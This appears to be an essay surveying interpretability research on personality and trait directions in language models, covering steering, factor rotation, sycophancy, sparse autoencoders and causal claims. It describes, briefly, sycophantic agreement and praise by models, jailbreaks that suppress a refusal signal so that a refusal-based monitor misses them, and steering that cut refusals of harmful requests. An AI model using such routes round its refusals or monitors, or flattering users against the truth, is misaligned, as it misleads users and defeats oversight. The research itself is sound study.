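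The angle between the directions for two traits means little unless we also know the angle between directions for two versions of the same trait. Noël's directions for "being evaluated", from differently worded prompts, also had an average cosine of 0.37, so rewording one concept moved its direction about as far as changing occupation did in Qwen. The methods differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it shows that judging by angle alone is risky.

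Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then steered the models with the directions, without any role prompt. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer against the rubrics for all six roles, and an answer counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. They ran the same test with random directions of the same size. The table gives each model's best setting, with changes in percentage points.

| | Qwen | Llama |
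|---|---|---|
| Rise in success on the steered role's rubric | 22.8 | 7.0 |
| Rise with a random direction | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Rise on the steered role's rubric minus the average rise on the other five | 24.7 | 9.0 |
| Answers from which the judge could name the steered role (about 17% without steering) | 36.9% | 26.5% |

The rises with random directions could be due to chance, so adding an arbitrary vector of that size is not enough to raise the scores. The third row rules out the explanation that steering only made the answers more professional or more confident, because scores on the other five rubrics would then have risen too. In Qwen they fell slightly on average. In Llama, almost half of the 9.0 points disappeared without the general professor, whose rubric is the easiest to satisfy.

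Llama's directions passed nearly the same geometric tests as Qwen's but barely steered the model, and at higher temperatures they had no clear effect. To check whether this was specific to roles, the researchers built a direction for answering in French. It produced clean, coherent French in 77% of Qwen's answers but in none of Llama's at any strength. The failure is therefore better evidence about how Llama responds to this kind of steering than about its occupational directions. Other researchers have steered the same model with a different method.

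The study is limited because the same model judged adherence and guessed the role, and the only human who checked its scores was one of the researchers, who looked at 50 pairs of answers. Occupations may also be easier to tell apart than warmth and agreeableness, because a prompt can spell out an occupation's habits. The design would still work for personality traits, and its crucial step, scoring every answer on every trait, takes little effort.

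### One name for several behaviours

Tests against neighbours can also show that one name, such as "refusal", covers several things (the jingle fallacy). Earlier work had found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and many researchers assumed that it also represented how harmful the request was. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

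"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compared activations at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse. Adding the direction found at either point made models refuse harmless requests, so a researcher who looked only at refusals would have mistaken the two directions for the same thing.

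Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by reversing the answer format. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging the request harmful therefore required an agreeable word. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The experiment is convincing because the two interpretations predict opposite answers. Some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, so a monitor that used the refusal direction to detect whether the model recognises harm would miss them.

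Sycophancy seems to divide in a similar way. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement occurs when a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5 even though it can give the correct answer. If the user believes it is 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever the answer.

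In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.99. The cosine fell to 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately in the last layers. The praise direction's cosine with both stayed below 0.2 throughout. A small cosine is weak evidence that two directions represent separate traits, so the steering results matter more. Averaged over layers, adding the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and changed neither of the other two by more than 1.0. Two smaller models showed the same pattern, though steering Llama-3.1-8B towards praise also changed its rate of agreement by 7.9 points.

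The separation was weaker in realistic conversations. When users kept pressing a false belief over several turns, the sycophantic agreement direction made the model give in earlier and the genuine agreement direction hardly did. But both directions made it change its position more often, by similar amounts. In the simple tests, sycophantic agreement always involves a false answer and genuine agreement a true one, so some of the difference between the two directions may concern truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty open.

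Sycophancy could be several traits even though earlier researchers succeeded in steering it with one direction. Suppose praise is (1, 0) and sycophantic agreement is (0, 1). A training set with equal amounts of both gives a direction along (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Adding this direction increases both behaviours, so steering appears to confirm that there is a single trait. A developer who removes a mixed direction to reduce sycophancy may also remove something useful. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained or steered not to yield to users may also stop changing its mind when a user gives it a good reason.

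Another proposal, from *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), is that sycophancy is a mixture of more basic traits. The paper uses HEXACO, a personality model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. Compliant agreement, for example, might combine gentleness and dependence with low diligence. In small Llama and Qwen models, the sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also noticeably similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because, in HEXACO, flattering people to get what you want is a sign of low honesty-humility.

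If the trait directions are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with the sycophancy direction add up to the share of that direction they explain. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, would explain only 0.25 + 0.09, or 34%. These cosines are only a start. A proper test would add the proposed mixture to a model's activations and see whether the model became sycophantic, as Jain and colleagues planned to do. Even a good fit would not show that extraversion is more basic than sycophancy, since which traits count as basic depends on the choice of axes.

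Researchers can also split a trait too finely. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), the same three researchers prompted Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Another model often confused these modes when reading the replies, but probes on Gemma's activations separated them perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Each mode had its own prompt, so the probes may have only detected which prompt Gemma had read.

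The researchers therefore removed the prompts and used situations that put different kinds of pressure on the model. New probes separated the modes with 97% accuracy, though the situations also differed in their wording. Probes that had to work across the two set-ups reached 82% after a correction. Jain and colleagues accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text rather than motives, and they call the names convenient handles. All three modes also shared one dominant direction, so the evidence doesn't yet rule out a jangle, in which the three names refer to what is mostly one thing.

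Researchers don't fully agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a survey in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours.

### A general good-bad factor

Another danger is that many trait names describe one broad quality. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when a general impression of someone influences every rating of them, as Thorndike noticed with teachers. A language model learns from text that praises some characters and condemns others, so its directions for kind, organised and outgoing people may all contain a large "good person" component.

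A single good-bad direction, reversed for neuroticism, could easily pass for five separate traits. Steering with the "agreeableness" direction would make the answers more agreeable, and steering with the "conscientiousness" direction would make them more conscientious. If researchers scored only the trait they were steering, all five experiments would succeed. Tests with adjectives would work too, since "reliable" and "friendly" are both compliments and "careless" and "cold" are both criticisms.

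Some of the data fit this picture. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, the agreeableness direction had cosines of 0.37 with openness, 0.33 with conscientiousness, 0.25 with extraversion and −0.55 with neuroticism, which are the signs a good-bad factor would produce. Bhandari and colleagues found that increasing openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, and they interpret this as movement along "a broader social axis". But the halo effect could also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may have given pleasant answers high marks for everything. Using a separate judge for each trait would help distinguish these explanations.

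Making trait directions perpendicular does not remove a factor they share. The three edges that meet at a corner of a cube are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.58 with the diagonal to the opposite corner. Similarly, five perpendicular trait directions can all point partly towards "good", each with a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45. If every pair of directions starts with a cosine of 0.3 (after reversing neuroticism), each direction has a cosine of 0.66 with their average. The symmetric procedure that Bhandari and colleagues used would reduce this only to 0.45, which may partly explain why their side effects persisted.

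But a good-bad factor can't explain everything. *PERSONA*'s "outgoing" and "careless" directions are close together, although "outgoing" is usually a compliment and "careless" a criticism. And if the factor were strong, steering Blas and colleagues' models towards conscientiousness should have made them less neurotic, which it rarely did.

In the occupational study, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues separated what the role directions share from what is specific to each. They averaged the six directions, and this common direction accounted for 36% to 76% of each role direction's squared length in Qwen. Steering with the common part raised success by 4.4 percentage points, while steering with the part specific to each role raised it by 16.9. Most of the effect came from what distinguished the roles, even though the common part was often larger. Researchers could run the same test on the five personality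 traits by reversing the neuroticism direction before averaging.

Researchers could also choose training texts in which approval and disapproval cancel out. "Cautious" and "timid" both describe avoiding risk, but only "cautious" is a compliment, and "bold" and "rash" differ in the same way. If *r* stands for avoiding risk and *g* for being good, then "cautious", "timid", "bold" and "rash" correspond roughly to *r* + *g*, *r* − *g*, −*r* + *g* and −*r* − *g*. Subtracting "rash" from "cautious" gives 2*r* + 2*g*, which mixes the trait with approval. Adding "cautious" and "timid" and subtracting "bold" and "rash" gives 4*r*, because the approval terms cancel.

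## Why these axes and not others?

"Cautious", "timid", "bold" and "rash" can be placed on two axes, one for risk avoidance and one for approval. They fit just as well on a different pair, with one axis running from "rash" to "cautious", which we could call prudence, and the other from "bold" to "timid", which we could call fearfulness. Each word now lies at the end of one axis, and risk avoidance is a mixture of prudence and fearfulness. We can't choose between the pairs from the positions of the words alone. Psychologists have argued about this problem for nearly a century, and researchers face it whenever they summarise a set of activations by a few axes and name those axes.

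### Rotation leaves the fit unchanged

Factor analysis explains many measurements by a small number of unobserved factors. In a mood study, the measurements could be people's ratings of how excited, happy, calm and tense they feel. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write the model as

*x* = *Bz* + *ε*

Here *x* is one person's list of ratings, *z* is that person's scores on the factors, and *ε* is noise. *B* is a table of loadings, which give the change in each rating when a factor rises by one unit.

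Let *P* be a rotation. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so *PP*ᵀ is the identity and

*Bz* = *BPP*ᵀ*z* = (*BP*)(*P*ᵀ*z*)

The rotated factors *P*ᵀ*z*, combined with the counter-rotated loadings *BP*, predict the same ratings for every person. If the original factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are the rotated ones. Infinitely many tables of loadings then fit the data equally well, and more data doesn't distinguish between them.

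Suppose the factors are valence (how pleasant a mood is) and arousal (how activated the person is), and "excited" has a loading of 0.7 on each. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one points towards pleasant, activated moods, which psychologists call positive activation, and the other towards unpleasant, activated moods, which they call negative activation. "Excited" then has a loading of (0.7 + 0.7)/√2 = 0.99 on positive activation and (0.7 − 0.7)/√2 = 0 on negative activation.

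| Mood word | Valence | Arousal | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Calm | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Tense | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.99 |

On the valence and arousal axes, "happy" is a pure mood and "excited" is a blend, but the rotated axes reverse this. Apart from noise, the model's prediction for how strongly two ratings vary together is the dot product of their loadings, which for "excited" and "happy" is 0.70 on either pair of axes.

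### Rival axes for mood and personality

In 1980 James Russell arranged mood words in a circle, the circumplex, with valence and arousal as its axes. David Watson and Auke Tellegen objected in 1985 that these axes did not pass through the densest clusters of words. They rotated the axes by 45 degrees and named the new ones High Positive Affect and High Negative Affect, as the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* describes.

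The names caused confusion for decades. "Positive affect" sounds like happiness, but on the rotated axes its high end is excitement, and a calm, contented person scores about zero. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024) describes the resulting misunderstanding as pervasive. Watson and Tellegen themselves later renamed the axes "positive activation" and "negative activation".

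The two camps also seemed to disagree about whether good and bad feelings are opposites or independent. Pleasant and unpleasant are two ends of one line on Russell's axes, while positive and negative affect are perpendicular on the rotated axes. Both descriptions can be true of the same data, because "positive" refers to a different direction in each. *In What Sense are Positive and Negative Affect Independent?*, a reply to Watson, Tellegen and Lee Anna Clark, accepts that happiness and unhappiness have a strong negative correlation and that the rotated axes are perpendicular in theory, but adds that the scales people normally use for positive and negative affect are not independent. Russell and Carroll hoped in 1999 that "quibbles on the sidelines" would not obscure how much the two sides agreed on. When psychologists compared four such sets of axes in two samples of about 200 people, they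 found huge but imperfect overlap.

Personality research had a similar dispute. Hans Eysenck described people by their extraversion and neuroticism. In 1970, Jeffrey Gray proposed that the more basic axes lay between these two. One was anxiety, which is highest in neurotic introverts, and the other was impulsivity, which is highest in neurotic extraverts. Gray based his argument on animal experiments, in which drugs that relieve anxiety reduced responses to punishment, rather than on a better fit to questionnaires. He linked each axis to a separate brain system.

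Meyer and Shack (1989), in *Structural Convergence of Mood and Personality*, analysed mood and personality together and found that extraversion shared a dimension with positive affect, and neuroticism with negative affect. This finding relates the mood plane to the personality plane but doesn't select axes in either. It seems to support Watson and Tellegen, because their mood axes match personality axes that Eysenck had found separately. But if that match is exact, turning the personality axes by 45 degrees, as Gray first proposed, makes them match Russell's mood axes instead. Anxiety (neuroticism minus extraversion) then lines up with displeasure, and impulsivity (neuroticism plus extraversion) with arousal.

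### What it takes to fix the axes

Louis Thurstone, who developed factor analysis with several factors in the 1930s, proposed choosing the rotation with "simple structure", in which each measurement depends on as few factors as possible, so that most loadings are near zero. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote his test. On a plot of any two factors, most points should lie near the origin or along two streaks, with few in between. Thurstone warned that if the points fill a circle evenly, the figure "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

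Henry Kaiser's varimax procedure (1958) automates the search. It rotates the axes until the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible, which pushes them to be either large or close to zero. In simple cases this amounts to maximising the sum of the loadings' fourth powers.

The mood circle shows how much this depends on the choice of measurements. If eight words are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, "happy" contributes 1 to the sum on Russell's axes and 0.5 on the rotated ones, and "excited" does the reverse. The total is 6 on both pairs of axes and at every angle between them, so varimax gives no reason to prefer one angle over another. If we add "enthusiastic", "nervous", "sluggish" and "relaxed", which lie close to Watson and Tellegen's axes, the total becomes 8 on Russell's axes and 10 on the rotated ones. If we instead add four words that lie on Russell's axes,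 such as "pleased" and "miserable", the totals are reversed. Drawing axes through the densest clusters also depends on the choice of words, because a questionnaire's author decides how many near-synonyms of each mood to include.

Another way to rule out rotation, Moran and Aragam explain, is to assume that each factor has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone. For moods, though, this only replaces the dispute over axes with one over whether "happy" or "excited" is a suitable anchor.

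The distribution of the factors can provide better evidence. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell showed that, among independent variables, only normally distributed ones look the same after any rotation. Two independent normal factors make a round cloud of points. Suppose instead that each factor is zero 90% of the time and otherwise 1 or −1. Nearly all the points away from the origin then lie on one of the two axes, forming a cross. A researcher who sees the cross rotated can still use its arms to find the original axes.

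The difference shows up in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, 10 for each factor in the example, and 6.5 for an equal mixture of the two factors, so searching for the heaviest tails recovers the original factors. Independent component analysis, a family of methods based on this idea, relies on the general result that if *x* = *Bz* and the factors are independent and not normally distributed, the data determine *B*, except for the order and scale of the factors. The result fails if two or more factors are normally distributed.

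Rohe and Zeng proved that principal component analysis followed by varimax also recovers independent factors if their tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution. They also showed that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has such tails. Thurstone was therefore unknowingly checking a condition under which rotation can find real factors when he looked for columns that were mostly zeros. In Rohe and Zeng's analysis of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the principal components showed clear streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines whether the method still works when the tails are barely heavier than normal or the number of factors grows.

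These results answer the old objection that rotation is only a convenience. Trait researchers can also plot two components and look for clear streaks, which support a particular rotation. If the plot shows a round cloud instead, it supports none. Independence is the harder condition to meet, because anxious texts are often sad as well.

### How names hide a bad choice

In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) tested the method on a case with a known answer. Tom Swift, a fictional analyst who knows nothing about geometry or metals, receives 63 rectangular metal boxes. Staff measure 11 properties of each box. Five of these (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determine the other six, which include volume and weight.

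Swift extracts principal components, keeps those that explain more variance than a single measurement does, and rotates them. Three factors explain 90.7% of the variance, and Swift names them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness". "Intensity" combines two different properties, density and cost per pound. These were correlated in a sample that included gold, but a sample with more lead and less gold might have separated them. When Swift adds nine more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, the analysis produces five factors, now including "impressiveness", "cohesiveness" and "transference".

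Armstrong concluded that factor analysis can't replace a theory stated in advance. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's choices rather than the method. Swift used a rotation that kept the factors uncorrelated, although the rules for generating the boxes made them correlate (at about 0.60 for thickness and width). He included volume, which is a product of three dimensions, although the model assumes sums. He also included only one measurement of cost per pound on its own. Preacher and MacCallum recommend rotations that allow factors to correlate, and argue that careful choices lead to meaningful results.

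Their criticism of the analysis is convincing, but it doesn't justify Swift's names. Nothing in the output distinguished "compactness" from a real property, and the high percentage of explained variance didn't indicate a problem. When Swift kept four factors instead of three, the new solution roughly separated thickness, length and width. Anyone who knows about boxes would prefer the four-factor solution, but Swift had no reason to.

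### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues had the same task, with characters instead of boxes. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "leviathan". In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different prompts. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations to get between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They then extracted principal components and named each one based on the roles at its two ends.

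To compare the components across models, they correlated the roles' positions on them.

| Component | Agreement between models | Names |
|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 for every pair | Role-playing ↔ Assistant-like (all three) |
| Second | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma | Collective ↔ Individual (Qwen and Llama), Informal ↔ Systematic (Gemma) |
| Third | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, close to zero with Gemma | Empathetic ↔ Blunt? (Qwen), Passionate ↔ Robotic? (Llama), Solitary ↔ Relational? (Gemma) |

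The first component is the best supported. Bards and ghosts lie at one end, and evaluators and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona falls almost at the edge of the range on this component and nearer the middle on the others. The question marks on the third component seem right, since a name that fits one model may not fit the next.

Principal components avoid the rotation problem only by adding a rule that the axis with the greatest spread comes first. The spread depends on which roles are included. In an invented example, fantastical roles are at (−2, 0), practical ones at (2, 0), warm ones at (0, 2) and cold ones at (0, −2). With two fantastical, two practical, one warm and one cold role, the squared distances total 16 along the first coordinate and 8 along the second, so the first component runs from fantastical to practical. Adding two more warm and two more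 cold roles raises the second total to 24, and the first component now runs from cold to warm, although the model hasn't changed. If we instead add only one warm and one cold role, the totals tie at 16, and every rotation of the axes explains the data equally well.

The later components might differ so much between models because some of them have similar spread. Small differences in the data can rotate two such components within the plane they share. Gemma's third component might therefore be a mixture of several of Llama's components. Researchers could check by trying to predict each role's position on Gemma's third component from its positions on Llama's first ten.

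According to *Factor Analysis* (2004), a reference entry, components do not exist apart from the variables that go into them. Lu and colleagues wrote their list of roles with the help of another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. The list includes "swarm", "hive" and "egregore" (a kind of group mind), which define one end of the "collective" axis in Qwen and Llama. A list of human occupations would probably not have produced that axis. The shared list also contributes to the agreement above 0.92, because all three models played the same characters under the same prompts. Lu and colleagues accept that their list is probably incomplete.

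When they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the names differed more between models than the components did. The first trait component correlates above 0.81 between every pair of models. They call it "Regulated ↔ Reactive" in Gemma and Qwen but "Agreeable ↔ Antagonistic" in Llama, because they gave two components the same name only if the correlation was above 0.85. A reader who saw only the names might think Llama's personality has a different main dimension.

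In their experiments, Lu and colleagues used an Assistant Axis defined as the default assistant's average activation minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. They recommend this contrast over the first component because the direction of greatest spread may not separate the assistant from other characters in every model. The two directions had a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. That is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the angle between them could still be almost 45 degrees, about the rotation that separates Russell's axes from Watson and Tellegen's.

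In their tests, the contrast worked as well as the first component for controlling behaviour. Its meaning is also clearer, since one end is defined as the default assistant. The other end still depends on which roles are on the list, because adding many similar roles would shift the average.

### Axes chosen by sparsity

Sparse autoencoders use a rule close to Thurstone's, since they rebuild each activation from only a few features. Suppose every activation is at either (3, 0) or (0, 2). With features along the two coordinate axes, each activation needs only one feature. If we rotate the features by 45 degrees, each activation needs two, so a penalty on active features favours the original directions. However, an autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so there are more ways to divide up the space than by rotating the axes.

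Sparsity does not determine a unique set of features, since autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that those with different starting weights shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break up activation space, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

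Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. The number of stable features depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity.

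| Type of autoencoder | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps only the 64 largest (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Learns a threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

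These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but they come from a smaller model and a different matching method. The matching rule is also loose for our purpose. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, so valence and positive activation would count as the same feature.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less. Their automatic descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Barez and colleagues likewise report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear when the starting point changes. This suggests that a feature such as OpenAI's "toxic persona" may be stable, but that would need its own test.

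Gerasimov and colleagues also found that individual unstable features disappeared between runs, but together they spanned much the same region of the space each time, as if each autoencoder had drawn different axes on the same plane. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data generated from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If a model's emotions lie close to a plane of valence and arousal, emotion features could be unstable in the same way. The study didn't test this, and most of its unstable features had nothing to do with emotion.

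Even when the set of features is perfectly stable, the same activation can sometimes be represented in more than one way. Suppose an autoencoder has separate features for valence, arousal and positive activation. It can represent an activation at (0.7, 0.7) as 0.7 of valence plus 0.7 of arousal, or as 0.99 of positive activation. Both are allowed if it can use two features at a time. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some sets of features, a second encoder exists that rebuilds the activations equally well but switches on different features for some inputs. They also show that the readings become nearly unique if the features that occur together are close to perpendicular and appear in varied enough combinations, and they propose changes to training that improve stability. Whether "the guilt feature was active" therefore depends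 on the encoder as well as on the direction.

### Valence and arousal inside a model

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, chose valence and arousal as their axes in advance, then searched for them in Llama 3.1 8B. They built a direction for each of 27 emotions from short texts that people had labelled, subtracting the average activation on neutral texts. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and looked for the combination of principal components that best predicted each set of ratings.

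The first component alone correlated at 0.89 with valence, while no single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal. Combining components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. With only 27 emotions, a combination of several components can fit well by chance, so a test on new material is more informative. When Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the two axes, the results correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word doesn't supply.

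Axes found from human ratings fit as well as or better than axes found from the model's own ratings, and the valence axis was much the same (cosine above 0.90). For arousal, the cosine was only guaranteed to be above 0.65, so the two versions of the axis could be up to 49 degrees apart. The arousal axis, which is the weaker one, therefore depends noticeably on who supplies the ratings.

Agreement with ratings can show that the plane contains information about valence and arousal, but not that these are the model's own axes. The regression is linear in the ratings, so if raters had scored positive activation (valence plus arousal, divided by √2), it would have returned the same combination of the fitted valence and arousal directions. Watson and Tellegen could have run the same analysis and found their axes in the same plane.

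The emotions also formed a rough circle in this plane, as in Russell's model. For Llama, their distances from the centre varied by about a quarter of the average distance. Sun and colleagues present the circle as a parallel with human psychology, which is interesting, but simple structure gives the least help in choosing axes when points are spread around a circle.

### Does intervention single out an axis?

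Researchers can change an activation in a network and observe the result, which they can't do with a table of correlations. Moran and Aragam list data from different environments, such as experiments that each alter one hidden factor, as an alternative to assumptions about the form of the model. Gray's argument from drugs also relied on intervention, since a drug that changed anxiety but not impulsivity would be a reason to treat anxiety as one thing.

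Steering doesn't automatically provide evidence for one set of axes over another. For small changes, the effect of adding two directions is roughly the sum of their separate effects. So if valence and arousal both steer a model, most directions between them will too, including positive activation.

How clean a steering effect looks depends on the scales that researchers use to score the output. Sun and colleagues steered Llama towards high arousal and had a separate program rate the text from 1 to 5. Arousal rose by 0.50 and valence hardly changed, so the direction looks like pure arousal. If the program had rated positive and negative activation instead, both would have risen by about 0.35, and the same direction would have looked like a blend of the two. Steering towards positive valence was less clean even on the original scales, raising valence by 0.75 and arousal by 0.49. Sun and colleagues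 attribute this to a known tendency in language for strongly pleasant or unpleasant text to seem more arousing.

Their results on refusal come closer to a real test. Lowering arousal raised the refusal rate from 20% to 86% on one benchmark, and raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5% on another. Random directions, including some in the same plane, had no systematic effect. Taken at face value, this means the arousal axis has a special role that rotated axes lack. But the result is puzzling, because a random direction in a plane has an even chance of lying within 45 degrees of the arousal axis or its reverse, and should then share much of its effect. Averaging over opposite directions could have hidden this. Separate results for each angle would show whether refusal depends on arousal in particular.

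Some axes could also be special because of how the network computes. A neuron in a feedforward layer takes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case outputs zero below a threshold. The weights define a direction, and the threshold applies only along that direction. If most neurons that respond to the mood plane had weights along valence or arousal, with few in between, that would be a reason to prefer Russell's axes. Weights spread evenly around the circle would be evidence that no pair is special. Either result would be more informative about the choice of axes than another correlation with ratings.

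### Choosing texts instead of a rotation

Most trait directions come from a labelled contrast, in which the average activation for one set of texts is subtracted from the average for another. This gives a single vector, so there is nothing to rotate, and the choice of texts determines the axis as the choice of rotation did before. In the mood plane, "happy" minus "sad" is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which is the valence axis. "Excited" minus "sluggish" is (0.7, 0.7) − (−0.7, −0.7) = (1.4, 1.4), which is positive activation. A researcher could reasonably label either "positive emotion", although they are 45 degrees apart and only the second gives contentment a score of zero.

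Readers can inspect the texts used to build a contrast and argue about whether they represent the trait. This is harder with a component, because its angle depends on hundreds of roles or millions of tokens. To defend the name "valence" against "positive activation", a researcher could build both directions and test them on texts about calm contentment, which should score higher on valence than on positive activation.

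## What does steering prove about a name?

A reading and a behaviour can be correlated because something else causes both. Conversations about exams might raise a model's projection on an "anxious" direction and also make it hedge, even if the direction had nothing to do with hedging. Steering rules out this explanation. If a researcher adds the direction to the activations without changing the prompt, and the model starts to hedge and double-check, the added vector caused the change. If random vectors of the same length have no such effect, disturbing the network is not enough to explain it.

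Some directions pass this test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction for whether a model's answers are correct. Steering along it from one extreme to the other had a total effect of 9.1 percentage points on 617 new questions, while random and perpendicular directions had no significant effect.

The effects of a named direction need to be compared with those of random vectors, which can also change a model's behavior a lot. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), researchers steered a model with a "pain" direction and offered it a button for relief. The model pressed again 58 percentage points more often after a sham button than after a real one, which looks like an attempt to escape pain. Under a random direction, the gap was 52 points. Martorell and Bianchi found that random directions could shift a small Llama model's self-ratings by up to 4 points on a 0-to-9 scale. A single random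 vector is therefore a weak control, and it is better to compare the named direction with the range of effects from many.

A direction can have effects that random directions lack and still have the wrong name. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) added a pain direction while a model completed prompts ending in "I feel:". Words such as "guilty" and "worthless" appeared in none of the completions without steering and in all ten at the highest strength. A random direction and a fear direction produced them in at most one of ten. But none of the study's 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. "Self-reproach" would fit this result better than "pain", but a sadness direction produced the same kind of words in six of ten completions, so even that name is doubtful. Comparing a direction with random vectors can rule out general disturbance as the cause of its effect, but testing its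 name requires comparing it with directions for similar traits.

### The claim each experiment supports

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, but the same distinctions apply to anxiety.

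| Experiment | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts anxious replies from the activations | The activations contain information about anxiety | Whether the model uses that information |
| Adding the direction makes replies more anxious on average | This change to the activations affects replies to the tested prompts | Whether the model has an internal variable for anxiety, and whether the effect extends to other prompts |
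| For one anxious reply, changing an activation and holding the rest fixed gives a calm reply | The activation made the difference in that case | Whether it would in other cases |

On this view, successful steering identifies a "control handle". Saying that the model represents anxiety along the direction is a stronger claim, because it means that an internal variable for anxiety helps produce the model's ordinary behaviour. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. That figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

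### Information the model does not use

*Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the word "epiphenomenal" for information that a probe can read but that has no causal connection to the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguished information that a probe can read from information that affects behaviour. The researchers told a model to deceive, had it judge statements true or false, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features related to a probe's direction. Removing features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their influence on the model's answers changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the features that ranked highly for both. The features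 that contributed most to the probe's reading therefore had less effect on the model's answers.

Even the features with a strong effect did not justify a name like "deception". Removing them did not make the model honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

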